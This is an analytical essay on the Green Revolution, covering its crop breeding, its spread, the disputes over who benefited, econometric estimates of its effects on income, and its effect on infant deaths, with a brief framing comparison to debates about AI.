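# The Green Revolution and AI: judging who gains and who loses from a technology that saves many lives

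## What the Green Revolution was and what is disputed about it

The Green Revolution was the spread of new varieties of wheat, rice and other food crops through the developing world from the mid-1960s. Plant breeders at research centres with public and charitable funding developed the varieties, and farmers grew them with chemical fertiliser and irrigation. The change came fastest in Asia. Between 1965, when both countries had record wheat harvests, and 1970, India's harvest rose from 12.3 million tonnes to 20 million and Pakistan's from 4.6 million to 8.4 million. These figures come from *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity* (Borlaug, 1970), the lecture that the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug gave on receiving the Nobel Peace Prize for his part in the work.

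People who argue about AI cite the Green Revolution because it is a recent case of a technology that spread within a few years, fed a great many people and, by some accounts, left others worse off. Advocates of AI point to the larger harvests to show the harm that delay can do. Critics point to indebted farmers and falling water tables, and ask who will be worse off because of AI.

### Short plants, fertiliser and water

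Older varieties of wheat and rice were tall, which limited how much fertiliser could raise their yields. Well-fed plants grew heavy heads of grain that bent the long straw until the crop fell over, a problem farmers call lodging. Borlaug's group in Mexico encountered it once their wheat reached about 4.5 tonnes a hectare. They searched wheats from around the world for a source of shortness, found one in the Japanese dwarf Norin 10, and from 1954 crossed it repeatedly with their best Mexican lines. The resulting plants could yield 9 tonnes a hectare under ideal conditions.

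*Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) explains that shortness raised yields in two ways. A short plant puts less of its energy into stalk and leaves and more into grain. Its stiff straw also holds a heavy head upright, so the farmer can apply fertiliser in doses that would topple a tall plant. By Borlaug's figures, a kilogram of nitrogen added 10 kilograms of grain to a tall variety's harvest and 20 to 25 kilograms or more to a short one's.

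Breeders and economists call such plants high-yielding varieties because they give more grain per hectare, especially with fertiliser and controlled water. Vandana Shiva, an Indian environmental campaigner, objected to the name in a 1991 article for *The Ecologist*, which GMWatch's *FOCUS ON ASIA* reprints. She preferred "high responsive varieties", because the seeds respond to fertiliser and water and, she wrote, do worse than native ones without them. Her point about the name is fair, but her claim about yields is too sweeping. In trials that the agronomist S. K. De Datta published in 1968, the new rice variety IR8 gave about 5 tonnes a hectare with no fertiliser and almost 10 under the best conditions. Research plots are a poor guide to yields in dry fields, though, and the largest gains did require fertiliser and controlled water as well as the new seeds.

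Sowing at the right time was also part of the package. Borlaug described a farmer who used to harvest one tonne of wheat in winter and one and a half tonnes of rice in summer from the same hectare. With the new seed, heavy fertiliser and timely sowing, he could harvest five tonnes of wheat and seven of rice. If he sowed at the wrong time, the total fell from twelve tonnes to seven.

In *The Green Revolution* (1968), William Gaud, who ran the US Agency for International Development (USAID), put the cost of growing IR8 at four times that of ordinary rice. Before planting, a farmer needed credit, a fertiliser dealer and some confidence about the price of grain. So the gains began on irrigated land, and much of the later criticism starts from that fact.

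### From Mexico to Asia, and the crops that had to wait

The breeding began in Mexico in 1943, when the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, joined the Mexican agriculture ministry in a research programme at the Mexican government's request. At the time, Mexico imported more than half its wheat, and its wheat fields averaged 750 kilograms a hectare. The breeders worked first on resistance to rust, a fungal disease, and released a resistant variety in 1948. To save time they grew two generations a year, one near sea level in Sonora as the days shortened in autumn, and the other at 2,500 metres near Toluca as the days lengthened in summer. The resulting wheats were insensitive to day length, and Borlaug thought the later move to India and Pakistan would have been impossible without this trait. Mexico became self-sufficient in wheat in 1956, five years before the short-strawed dwarf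 varieties reached its farmers, so short straw explains only part of Mexico's gains.

Rice followed in 1960, when the Rockefeller and Ford Foundations and the Philippine government founded the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) at Los Baños. Its staff collected some 10,000 varieties. In 1962 they made the cross that led to IR8, between Peta, a tall rice of Indonesian origin, and Dee-geo-woo-gen, a short one from Taiwan. Nobody had bred tropical rice on this scale before. Gollin and colleagues report that IRRI's breeders averaged over 2,500 crosses a year in the early period, whereas India's entire national rice programme had been making a few dozen.

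The seeds reached Asian farmers in 1965 and 1966. Borlaug had taken dwarf wheats to India for trials in 1963. In 1965 Pakistan imported 350 tonnes of seed and India 250, for testing on farms. India imported 18,000 tonnes in 1966, and Pakistan imported 42,000 in 1967. IRRI sent its first high-yielding rice to national research programmes in 1965 and had fully developed IR8 by 1966. By 1977–78 the new wheats covered about two-thirds of the wheat land in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan.

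The new rice spread less evenly because IR8 did not suit the monsoon areas of India or what is now Bangladesh. Evenson and Gollin (2001), in *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century*, report that the first short varieties would, on their own, have spread to only about 35 percent of India's rice land. Later varieties, bred to resist pests and diseases, raised the share above 80 percent.

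High-yielding varieties of other crops came later. The Mexican programme grew into an international centre for wheat and maize (CIMMYT), centres in Nigeria and Colombia worked on other tropical crops from 1967, and in 1971 the donors formed the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research (CGIAR) to support the network. But breeders produced few high-yielding varieties of sorghum, millet and barley until the 1980s. Those of cassava and most other root crops came later still, and the gains in cassava and sorghum were modest. Cassava breeders had almost nothing comparable to the decades of earlier work in Japan, Europe and North America that wheat and rice breeders had started from.

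Seeds bred for one region also tend to do poorly in others. Evenson and Gollin note that hybrid maize took about twenty years to spread from Iowa to Alabama, because Alabama needed its own varieties. In the 1960s and 1970s, breeding programmes in sub-Saharan Africa tried to avoid breeding local varieties by bringing in ones from Asia and Latin America. Few farmers planted them, except for the wheat.

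The Green Revolution therefore lasted much longer than the burst of harvests that made it famous. Evenson and Gollin count more than 8,000 new varieties of eleven crops between 1965 and 1998. National programmes bred most of them, often from parent plants that the international centres supplied. Breeding contributed most to growth in the 1980s, when popular accounts treated the revolution as over.

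### Hunger and the Cold War

The funders had humanitarian and political motives. After the Second World War, many people in rich countries came to believe that their countries had a duty to help the newly independent states of Asia and Africa develop, and by the mid-1960s well-informed observers were predicting prolonged famine in Asia. Western governments also feared that hungry peasants would turn to communism. According to Gollin and colleagues, it was presumably no coincidence that the United States supported rice research while it was gradually entering a war in Indochina.

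The name "Green Revolution" is Cold War rhetoric. Gaud coined it in March 1968 to contrast the new harvests with the "Red Revolution" of the Soviets and the "White Revolution" of the Shah of Iran. He was asking his audience to fight for an aid programme that had passed the House of Representatives by eight votes. The Mexican work began before the Cold War, but the Cold War helps to explain the funding that followed.

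Shiva takes a harsher view of the motives, arguing that the foundations, the World Bank and USAID pushed intensive farming to defuse demands for land redistribution, and that Western chemical companies wanted customers. Gaud's speech supports part of this. He said that USAID was making policy reforms a condition of food aid and loans, that fertiliser was fast becoming the largest item in its programme, and that the agency was backing American firms that wanted to build fertiliser plants abroad. The Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that favours technological answers to environmental problems, gives more of the credit to independent India. It lists the country's own land reform and public food distribution, along with the seeds, among the reasons famine receded.

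Whether the funders acted out of charity or fear of revolution, we cannot infer from their motives how well the programme fed people or how far it emptied their wells. But the motives do help economists measure the effect of the seeds. The funders worried about famine and revolt and were not picking countries that already looked set to grow rich. This is one of the reasons Gollin and colleagues give for treating the arrival dates of the seeds as independent of each country's economic prospects. Assuming that independence lets them separate the effect of the seeds from that of other changes at the time.

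### Three claims that people run together

A person who calls the Green Revolution a success may mean that its total benefit was large, that the poor shared in it, or that the damage it did was acceptable. Most mean all three, and people often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the others.

New seed might double a district's harvest. If landowners then raise rents enough to take the whole gain, the total benefit is large but the labourers get none of it. If instead wages rise and bread becomes cheaper, the poor share in the benefit, but the damage may still be too great if irrigation pumps will empty the aquifer within forty years. A slightly better millet that needs no pump might add only 5% to the harvest of the poorest farmers. The total benefit would be small, but nearly all of it would go to the poor and nobody would be harmed.

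Whether damage is "acceptable" is also a different question from the other two, because the answer depends on how people weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Two people could agree on every measurement of grain, wages and groundwater and still disagree about it.

All three claims need a comparison with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the technology had arrived later or not at all. The benefit of the technology is the difference between that and what did happen. Comparing harvests before and after 1965 does not measure this difference, because harvests also depend on the weather. Gaud himself admitted that good monsoons had helped produce the record crops.

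Evenson and Gollin used a computer model of world food markets to test two counterfactuals. In the first, developing countries got no gains from plant breeding after 1965, while rich countries improved their crops as they did in reality. Food crop prices in 1999 were 35 to 66 percent higher than their actual level. They note that many people expect a larger increase. The increase was limited because farmers in rich countries would have responded to high prices by growing and exporting more. In the second, the international centres never existed and national programmes carried on alone, and about 60 percent of the Green Revolution still happened. The benefits of the seeds are therefore a good deal larger than the benefits attributable to IRRI, CIMMYT and their sister centres. Gollin and colleagues prefer to ask what a ten-year delay would have done, because it is hard to believe that nobody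 would ever have bred these plants. They estimate that such a delay would have reduced income per person in 2010 by 17 percent.

Shiva uses a different counterfactual, in which India continues the land reform and village-by-village soil improvement that she says it was pursuing before the mid-1960s. She holds that total crop production grew faster then than it did afterwards. If India could have continued on that path, the new seeds displaced something good. Her growth comparison is weak support, because total production can rise through ploughing new land as well as through better yields, and Borlaug argued that the crowded parts of Asia had little new land left. It is still reasonable to ask what India would have done without the new seeds. Scientific American's *Farm Protests in India Are Writing the Green Revolution’s Obituary* mentions recent scholars who doubt that India was short of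 food overall in the 1950s. If they are right, the benefit of the new seeds was smaller.

The main commentators split differently on each claim. Borlaug had no doubt that the benefit was large, but he was more cautious than many of his admirers about how widely it was shared. He told his Nobel audience that the gains so far were confined to wheat, rice and maize, mostly on irrigated land, and that nobody had solved the problem of getting food to people who had no money to buy it. He accepted that abundance brought problems of its own, but preferred them to famine. He counted the 70,000 private wells that Indian farmers sank in the 1969–70 season among the achievements, whereas Shiva, writing twenty years later, counted Punjab's wells among the harms.

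The early critics mostly accepted the growth but objected to how its gains were distributed. In *India's Green Revolution*, the political scientist Francine Frankel (1971) wrote that the new farm policy offered hope of escape from poverty but also widened disparities, which might undermine political stability in the countryside. The economist Keith Griffin, whose work on the Green Revolution centred on inequality, agreed in the *Introduction* to *The Political Economy of Agrarian Change* (Griffin 1979) that food supplies per person were better than in the mid-1960s, except possibly in Africa.

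In *Controversy About Agricultural Technology*, the agricultural economist Ruttan (2002) describes what such critics feared. Large farmers would get the seed, information and credit first. They would use their profits to buy out small farmers, who could not afford the fertiliser, and then replace labourers with machines. Ruttan concludes that the critics turned out to be wrong and that many had written too early, with too little data. He grants that the new technology reinforced inequality where land ownership was already very unequal.

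Shiva rejects all three claims. She opens her article by stating that the Green Revolution "has been a failure", and she names the winners as chemical and machinery companies, dam builders and large landowners. The Scientific American article takes a position between hers and Griffin's. It accepts that the revolution delivered cheap cereals but denies that it was just or sustainable.

Recent economists have done the most to measure the total benefit. Evenson and Gollin, in *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000*, conclude that consumers generally gained from cheaper food, while farmers gained only where their costs fell by more than their prices. In reply to environmental critics, they say it is unclear what alternative would have fed the growing population with less harm (quoted in Mantell 2003, a SciDev.Net news report on the study). These economists are not wholly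 detached from their subject, since a CGIAR panel commissioned the 2001 study, and Gollin was serving on that panel while he and his colleagues wrote early drafts of the 2021 paper. The 2021 paper has the stronger design because it compares crops that received new seed with crops that had not yet done so, and relies less on a model's assumptions. Its main outcome is national income per person, which helps show the size of the benefit but not how it was divided among households within each country.

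## How much the new seeds raised incomes

How much the new seeds raised incomes depends on what we assume would have happened otherwise. In a country with an income per person of 100, income might have been 49 if the new seeds had never existed, 83 if they had arrived ten years late, or 90 if other breeders or another way of farming had done most of the same work on time. The gain is then 51, 17 or 10. Gollin and colleagues estimated the first two figures for the developing world as a whole. The third is invented for illustration, because they discuss replacement without putting a number on it.

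The ten-year delay scenario covers only the case in which national programmes or companies bred the same kind of seed later, not different approaches such as the land reform and soil improvement that Shiva preferred.

### Comparing crops with and without new seed

Rice yields rose after 1966, but so did the use of fertiliser and machinery on many crops. To isolate the effect of the seeds, Gollin and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in crops that received the technology with the change in crops that did not. For example, if rice yields in a country rose by 40 percent while taro yields rose by 10 percent, the researchers would attribute only the difference of 30 percentage points to the new rice, because better roads or better weather would have helped both crops.

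For each crop, they first found the year in which an international centre released the first variety it had bred itself: 1965 for wheat, 1966 for rice and maize, 1974 for cowpeas, 1979 for barley, 1983 for sorghum, 1984 for cassava and 1990 for yams. They used the same date for every country, whether or not its farmers planted the seed. If they had used each country's actual date of adoption, they might have mistaken the effects of good government for the effects of the seed, since a well-run country may both adopt early and have faster economic growth for other reasons.

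Their data cover 90 developing countries from 1945 to 2010. They compared sixteen crops that received new varieties with one another and with nine minor crops that breeders had largely ignored, including taro, quinoa and buckwheat. They compared crops only within the same country and year, so a drought or a road programme that affects every crop equally does not affect the results.

In the ten years before new seeds for a crop were released, its yields followed the same trend as those of other crops. Relative to other crops, its yields were 9 percent higher ten years after the release and 75 percent higher after forty years. The gain grew slowly because farmers adopted the seeds gradually and breeders kept improving them. Wheat and maize gained about 1.4 percent a year, rice about 1.2 percent, and cassava 0.7 percent. The estimate for millet, 0.2 percent, is too small to distinguish from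 zero.

This is the strongest part of the study, but it measures the yields of some crops relative to others. If a farmer moves fertiliser from taro to rice, rice yields rise and taro yields fall, and the method attributes the whole change in the gap to the new rice. Gollin and colleagues adjust for changes in the area planted, but that does not solve this problem. Their estimate also includes the effect of the extra fertiliser that farmers bought to suit the new seed. That is reasonable if we want the effect of the whole package, but farmers' profits rose by less than the value of the extra harvest because they had to pay for the fertiliser.

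### From crops to countries

The next step turns the gains for each crop into a predicted gain for each country. Gollin and colleagues weighted each crop by its share of the value of the country's food crops in 1961–64, before the new seeds arrived:

predicted yield level = sum over crops of (early share of output × e^(annual gain × years since release))

A level of 1.5 means the seeds raised yields by 50 percent. Two hypothetical countries that grow only rice and cassava show how the weighting works. By 2010, the seeds have raised rice yields by 1.15 percent a year for 44 years, which multiplies them by e^(0.0115 × 44), or 1.659. They have raised cassava yields by 0.68 percent a year for 26 years, which multiplies them by 1.194.

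- The first country began with 80 percent rice and 20 percent cassava. Its predicted level is 0.8 × 1.659 + 0.2 × 1.194 = 1.57, a gain of 57 percent.
- The second began with 20 percent rice and 80 percent cassava. Its predicted level is 0.2 × 1.659 + 0.8 × 1.194 = 1.29, a gain of 29 percent.

Even if the two countries have equally good farmers and governments, their predicted gains differ, only because breeders started work on rice earlier and improved it more. The weights stay fixed, so the predictions don't change if the second country's farmers later switch to rice. Across the real countries, the average predicted gain by 2010 was 44 percent.

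Gollin and colleagues then asked whether countries with larger predicted gains became richer. They multiplied each country's predicted gain (in logarithms) by the share of its workers who farmed in 1961, since better seed matters more where more people farm. They compared the result with GDP per person, again looking at changes over time. The coefficient was 2.75, which implies that if 70 percent of workers farmed in both of the imaginary countries, the seeds made the rice country about 46 percent richer relative to the cassava country by 2010.

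They used these estimates to calculate how the developing world would have looked in 2010 under each counterfactual. To model the ten-year delay, they assigned each country in 2010 its predicted yield gain from 2000.

| Change from what actually happened | Ten years late | 25 years late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food crop yields in 2010 | −15% | −33% | −49% |
| GDP per person in 2010 | −17% | −36% | −51% |
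| GDP per person in today's least developed countries | −19% | −40% | −55% |
| Population in 2010 | +4% | +10% | +18% |
| Total GDP, 1965–2010 | −12% | −23% | −29% |

The ten-year delay would have cost an average of 1,273 dollars per person in 2010, after adjusting for differences in the cost of living. In today's least developed countries, the loss would have been 392 dollars. That is 19 percent of their income, so the lower dollar figure does not mean that the poorest countries gained least. The average is high partly because the sample includes countries such as South Korea and Chile, which had become fairly rich by 2010.

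The loss from 1965 to 2010 adds up to about 83 trillion dollars, or roughly one year of world GDP today. The international research centres now spend close to 1 billion dollars a year, so even if the estimate were ten times too high, the research would have paid for itself many times over.

The "never" column is much less reliable. Every country in the sample had some new seed by 2010, and even the least affected had a predicted gain of about 14 percent, so the authors had to extrapolate beyond their data. They also had to assume that no other source of growth would have replaced the seeds. They call this counterfactual "somewhat implausible", and the claim that the Green Revolution doubled incomes depends on it.

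### Why incomes rose by more than harvests

A 17 percent loss of income is surprisingly large for a 15 percent loss of yields. If farming makes up 30 percent of an economy, producing 15 percent less directly reduces GDP by only 4.5 percent. The rest of the 17 percent has to come from indirect effects, or from something other than the seeds that was wrongly counted as their effect.

Gollin and colleagues think that higher yields raised incomes indirectly, mainly by moving people out of farming. In their model, people need a fixed amount of food and the country grows all of it. When each hectare yields more, it takes fewer farmers to feed everyone, and the rest can move to other jobs, such as factory work. In poor countries these jobs usually produce more per worker, so the move raises income further. The data fit this account. A 10 percent gain in predicted yields went with a fall of about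 a tenth in the share of workers who farm, for example from 60 percent to 54. The income gains also started late, about ten years after the first seeds.

Yields also rose because farmers shifted land towards the improved crops and gave up poorer fields. The 44 percent gain excludes this reallocation because it holds land and labour fixed. In the table, which includes it, yields are 49 percent lower without the seeds, so the seeds almost doubled them. The extra gain from reallocation is uncertain, though, and may have been small.

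The second indirect effect is smaller families. Gollin and colleagues found that fewer infants and adults died where the seeds raised yields most, but births fell by even more. Their explanation is that parents with higher incomes chose to have fewer children and to educate them for longer. Many people had once expected more food to lead to more people, leaving everyone as poor as before. If the seeds had arrived ten years later, the developing world would have had 223 million more people in 2010.

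Smaller families raise income per person because a larger share of the population is of working age. "Two Blades of Grass" attributes about a fifth of the income effect to this. Part of the gain comes from dividing output among fewer people, so a ten-year delay would have lowered total GDP in 2010 by 13 percent, compared with 17 percent for GDP per person.

The population figure deserves less confidence than the income figure. Before 1965, population was already growing faster in countries that grew a lot of wheat, rice and maize than in other countries. Correcting for this makes the estimated effect larger. But controlling for latitude, desert and tropical land halves the main estimate, which is then no longer distinguishable from zero.

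### Would the rice countries have grown anyway?

The income estimate depends on the seeds' release dates being unrelated to which countries' economies were about to grow. There is reason to believe this, because funders feared famine and earlier breeding in rich countries had given wheat, rice and maize a head start. The centres also gave their seed away, and farmers could save it and share it with neighbours, so a country did not need a strong government or a rich seed industry to obtain it.

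Gollin and colleagues also tested whether the seeds had gone to countries that were already growing faster, and found no sign of it. Before 1965, countries that specialised in wheat, rice and maize were growing at about the same rate as others. The yield gains that the method predicts for the 1970s do not explain which countries grew faster in the 1950s.

Even if the dates were independent of growth, the mix of crops each country grew may not have been. Rice is the main crop across most of South-East Asia, so comparing rice countries with others partly means comparing Asia with Africa and Latin America. Several Asian economies began growing quickly in the 1970s and 1980s for reasons that had little to do with rice. South Korea, for example, grew largely by exporting manufactured goods. Tests on the years before 1965 cannot detect these booms, because they began later.

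The authors checked some alternative explanations. Controlling for latitude, climate, malaria and distance from the coast lowers the income coefficient from 2.75 to about 2.2. Controls for trade and market reforms barely change it. None of these controls lets each region follow its own path over time, which would be the most direct way to separate the effect of rice from the effect of being in Asia.

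When they leave rice out of the predicted gains, the coefficient falls to 1.0 and is no longer statistically significant. They reply that this test puts rice countries in the comparison group even though those countries benefited from the new rice, and that both rice and the other crops matter when they enter the two separately. This is a fair reply, but the result still depends heavily on rice, the major crop most concentrated in a single region. If Asia also boomed for other reasons, the 17 percent is too high, and we can't tell from these checks by how much.

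The estimate also depends on which countries are included. The main sample leaves out the ten countries that produce the most oil per person, as well as Botswana, which depends on diamonds. Adding the resource-rich countries that have farm data lowers the coefficient to 1.5, and a result that large would arise by chance about 17 percent of the time if the seeds had no effect. Botswana and Equatorial Guinea account for most of the drop. Leaving them out is sensible because both grew extremely fast from diamonds or oil and gained little from new seed, but it is uncomfortable that two small countries can change the estimate so much.

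Statistical error adds to this uncertainty. The 95 percent range around the coefficient of 2.75 runs from about 1.0 to 4.5, so the rice country's advantage in the two-country example could be between 15 and 84 percent. Scaling the headline figure in the same way gives a loss of 7 to 26 percent of income per person from a ten-year delay, or about 10 percent with the coefficient of 1.5. These calculations are rough, but they show why "17 percent" should not be quoted as a precise measurement.

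### What the income figure leaves out

The method compares countries, so it cannot detect effects that all of them share. Suppose new seed in Asia lowers the world price of rice. People in African cities who eat imported rice are better off, but the method measures only how much more Asia gained than Africa, so it leaves out the benefit to Africa. An African farmer who sells rice at the lower price is worse off, and this makes Asia's gain look larger than it was. Leaving out world prices could therefore bias the estimate in either direction.

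GDP is also an incomplete measure of how well people live. It does not count an infant's survival as a benefit in itself, or subtract the water a farmer pumps from a shrinking aquifer. The authors acknowledge that they leave out both environmental damage and health. A national average also cannot show whether a landless labourer shared in the gain.

### Evidence that better harvests held back towns

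In *Agricultural Development and Structural Change, Within and Across Countries*, Moscona (2019) found that the Indian districts with the best new harvests industrialised more slowly than others, the opposite of what we might expect if higher yields push workers into factories. His working paper compares 271 districts between the censuses of 1961 and 1981.

Moscona predicted the rise in each district's harvest per hectare from how much its land stood to gain from the new seeds, rather than from which crops it had been growing. He measured this potential gain using models from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which estimate how much each small square of land could yield, given its climate, with traditional varieties and with modern ones. Districts with a larger gap between the two stood to gain more. The gap predicted the actual rise in harvests per hectare from 1964 to 1981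 but not from 1957 to 1964, before the seeds came, as we should expect if it picks up the effect of the seeds.

In the districts that gained most, farm wages rose, more men could read, and more villages had roads and medical centres. But more people also worked on farms. Where productivity growth was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between districts), manufacturing employment was a fifth of a standard deviation lower. Towns were also smaller, partly because fewer people moved in from other districts.

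Trade can explain why better harvests shrink manufacturing in a district even if they expand it in a country. When a district's land becomes more productive, the district can sell wheat to the rest of India and buy cloth and tools in return. Farming then pays better than factory work, so people stay on the land. In a country closed to trade, extra wheat has no buyer once everyone has enough to eat, so some farmers must find other work. The districts Moscona studied fit this pattern. Manufacturing shrank more where more people had worked in trade and commerce in 1961, and urban population grew in the quarter of districts with the least trade.

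Adding up local results can also mislead. Cheap wheat from one district may feed factory workers in a city several hundred kilometres away. In a comparison of districts, the city's growth then makes the wheat district look worse, although the same seeds made both better off. The country as a whole can therefore gain even if some districts lose industry.

This does not fully reconcile the two studies, because Moscona also compared 115 countries from 1961 to 1990 and found no gain in national income on average. Where the seeds could raise yields most, a larger share of workers stayed in farming and fewer people lived in towns. Income rose in the quarter of countries least open to trade and fell in those that traded more than the median. He suggests that workers and firms become more productive as they gain experience in manufacturing, so a country that specialises in farming gives up some later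 growth.

In the 2018 working paper of the rival study, Gollin and colleagues used data on how widely farmers had planted the seeds, and estimated that 10 percentage points more adoption raised GDP per person by about 15 percent. Moscona objected to this version that countries which adopt quickly may differ in other ways, and that countries with different crops may have been on different income trends. The 2021 version uses release dates instead, which answers the first objection, but the second still applies.

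Gollin and colleagues find a large effect, with a coefficient of 2.4, even when they stop in 1990. So the gap doesn't seem to come from his data ending that year, before much of the growth in Asia.

Moscona's national results also have weaknesses. Across countries, his measure of potential predicts actual harvests only just well enough to meet the usual statistical standard, so the estimates based on it are shaky. His income comparison includes rich countries and treats them as switching to modern seed from the mid-1960s, when many of them already had it. His district results are more convincing because the measure predicts harvests better across districts and all the districts share one national government.

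The 2021 study is the better guide to national incomes, but its results for Asia are in doubt, so a ten-year delay could well have lowered incomes by nearer 10 percent than 17. Trade may explain part of the remaining disagreement. Gollin and colleagues' model implies that a country open to trade would move into farming when its yields rise, much as Moscona's districts did. In their data, though, workers on average left farming as yields rose, as the model implies for a country closed to trade. Only Moscona separates countries by how much they traded in 1960, so the average gain that Gollin and colleagues report could hide losses in the countries that traded most.

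## How many lives were saved, and the harms to health

Higher incomes matter partly because they keep people alive. Admirers of the Green Revolution usually praise it for saving lives rather than raising incomes, and the best-known claim is that Norman Borlaug saved a billion people. To judge that claim, we first have to decide what counts as saving a life.

A life saved is a death averted at a given age, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a girl born in Bihar in 1975 survives her first year, but would have died as an infant if the new seeds had come ten years later. A study of infant deaths counts this as one death averted, whether she later dies of measles at three or of a stroke at eighty.

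Figures for lives saved often measure something else, such as extra grain or population growth. Extra grain saves no lives if the families who eat it would otherwise have eaten millet or imported wheat. The number of people an avoided famine would have killed depends on whether relief would have come. Population growth also depends on how many children people choose to have, so it can't be used as a count of lives saved.

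### The claim that Borlaug saved a billion lives

Published claims about how many lives Norman Borlaug saved differ about a thousandfold. The subtitle of Gregg Easterbrook's 1997 profile in The Atlantic, *Forgotten Benefactor of Humanity*, credits Borlaug with saving "literally millions of lives". Obituaries in 2009 gave hundreds of millions. In *Norman Borlaug's Complicated Legacy* (History News Network, 2009), the historian Nick Cullather noted that writers for The Atlantic and Reason had claimed billions without citing data. *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World*, a UC San Diego press release about a study of infant deaths, also gives a billion without a source. Even an admirer of Borlaug, writing for Econlib in 2014, thought that number seemed exaggerated.

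Cullather traces the claim to forecasts from the 1960s. In *The Population Bomb*, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s. They did not starve, so admirers concluded that the new seeds had saved them. That follows only if Ehrlich's forecast would have come true without the seeds. But he had said that people would starve despite any emergency programmes, and since he was wrong about that, there is little reason to trust his forecast for a world without the seeds.

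Counting people fed also gives a number in the billions. In 2003, MIT Technology Review reports, Borlaug argued that farming without chemical fertiliser could feed only four billion of the 6.2 billion people then alive. This argument is about how much food the world can grow. It doesn't work as a count of deaths averted, because without the new seeds farmers would have ploughed more land and rich countries would have exported more grain. According to Easterbrook's figures, quoted in The Patriot Post's *The Man Who Hated Hunger*, the world grew 692 million tons of grain in 1950 and 1.9 billion in 1992, when it had 5.6 billion people. At the 1992 average per person, the 1950 harvest would have fed about 2 billion, so counting this way would imply that bigger harvests saved 3.6 billion lives in 42 years.

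A billion lives saved over the 43 years from 1966 to Borlaug's death would average 23 million deaths averted a year. Roughly 50 million people died each year worldwide in that period, from all causes. The claim therefore implies that without the seeds, annual deaths would have averaged nearly 50% higher for four decades. I know of no study that finds anything close to this.

The evidence that the seeds prevented one particular famine is also thin. According to Cullather, CIA analysts thought Indian and Pakistani farmers had planted too little of the new wheat to explain the record harvest of 1968, and credited the weather. China's harvests had also recovered, without dwarf wheat. He adds that the United States had been selling surplus grain cheaply in Asia, which discouraged farmers there from growing their own. Borlaug put the increase in the harvest at 11 million tons, the amount the United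 States had shipped in 1966. If those shipments would have continued without the new wheat, some of that wheat replaced imports rather than feeding people who would have gone without.

These are good reasons to doubt the famine story, but they are little help in judging whether the seeds saved lives. Poor children die in ordinary years too, often from infections that a better-fed child would survive. We need records of individual children to detect those deaths.

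### Infant deaths in 37 countries

The broadest evidence comes from von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues (2020), in *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution*. They used surveys in which women aged 15 to 49 listed every child they had borne and whether each had survived. Their sample has over 600,000 children, born between 1961 and 2000 in 21,604 rural places in 37 developing countries. They included only mothers who had never moved, so they knew where each child had spent its first year.

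Most countries have no record of which villages planted the new seeds, so the researchers predicted the share of each village's cropland planted with them. They combined a map of what each place grows with national figures on how much of each crop farmers had switched to new varieties. For example, if new varieties cover 50 percent of a country's wheat land and 10 percent of its millet land, a village that grows 80 percent wheat and 20 percent millet gets a predicted share of 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 percent. A village with the opposite mix gets 18 percent. The predictions matched actual planting fairly well in India, where district records exist.

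They then used difference-in-differences, comparing places within the same country and year, to test whether infant deaths fell faster where the predicted share rose faster.

Infant deaths did fall faster in those places. Where the share of land under new seeds was 17 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), infant mortality was 1.3 percentage points lower. At the level of planting that developing countries had reached by 2000, the seeds and the inputs that came with them had lowered infant mortality by an estimated 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points. For comparison, 18 percent of infants in the sample died in 1961–65 and 8 percent in 1995–2000.

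The number of deaths averted follows by multiplication. New varieties covered 63 percent of the land under the crops studied, weighted by population. One of the main estimates is that going from no new seeds to complete coverage lowers infant mortality by 6.7 points, and 0.63 × 6.7 gives 4.2 points, near the middle of the authors' range. About 114 million children were born in the developing world in 2000:

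- low estimate: 114 million × 0.024 = 2.7 million deaths averted a year
- high estimate: 114 million × 0.053 = 6.0 million deaths averted a year

The authors round this to 3 to 6 million a year. The "over 100 million" in the university's headline is a running total. If the yearly number rose steadily from zero in 1961, the total would be between 53 and 118 million by 2000, and even the low estimate would exceed 100 million by 2020.

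Infant mortality fell more in poor families. When the share of land under new seeds rose by 10 percentage points, infant mortality fell by 0.70 points among most mothers and by 0.99 points among those who worked for wages on farms. It also fell more among mothers who could not read. This is some evidence against the view that only landowners benefited, though it doesn't show how much money each group gained.

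Boys also gained more than girls. The same 10-point rise lowered deaths by 1.1 points among boys and by 0.3 points among girls, and the figure for girls is too small to distinguish from zero. Male infants are biologically more fragile, so better feeding may help them more. Parents may also have spent the extra income on sons. Girls did benefit in countries where girls and boys attended school in more equal numbers, which supports the second explanation, but the authors don't consider this conclusive.

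### How far to trust the 3 to 6 million

Von der Goltz and colleagues tested their result in many ways, and it mostly held up. Infant deaths had not already been falling faster in the places that later gained most. To rule out the possibility that good government at home drove both the spread of the seeds and infant survival, they replaced each country's planting figures with those of its neighbours, and the effect did not shrink. When they shuffled the predicted shares at random among places within each country, an effect this large almost never appeared.

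I am less confident in extending the result from the sample to the whole developing world. The estimate applies a rate from rural families who had never moved to every birth, including births in towns, where the study found no effect. If two-thirds of births were rural and the seeds had no effect in towns, the range would drop to about 2 to 4 million. But the method cannot detect a nationwide fall in food prices, which would have helped town families most, so leaving out towns would probably make the estimate too low.

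The regional results are also uneven. In India, Bangladesh and Nepal together, the estimated effect is almost three times the global one. Adding just Cambodia and the Philippines cuts the estimate by nearly nine-tenths, to a figure that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for all infants in sub-Saharan Africa is equally small and uncertain, although the one for boys is clearer. About three-quarters of the children in the sample lived in Africa and none in China, although most births in the developing world were in Asia.

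Comparing siblings is a harder test, because children of the same mother share her schooling, her caste and many of her other circumstances. In the 37-country data, comparing only siblings gives a smaller effect, which is statistically clear only for boys.

The sibling test worked better in India. In *The Green Revolution and Infant Mortality in India*, Bharadwaj, Fenske and colleagues (2020) matched actual records of how much land each district planted with high-yielding varieties each year to about 330,000 births between 1966 and 1999. Infant mortality averaged 9.8 percent in their sample, and it was 0.50 percentage points lower when the share of land under the new seeds was 21 points (one standard deviation) higher. Among children of the same mother, those born when the seeds were more widespread were more likely to survive, by about the same margin as in the main comparison.

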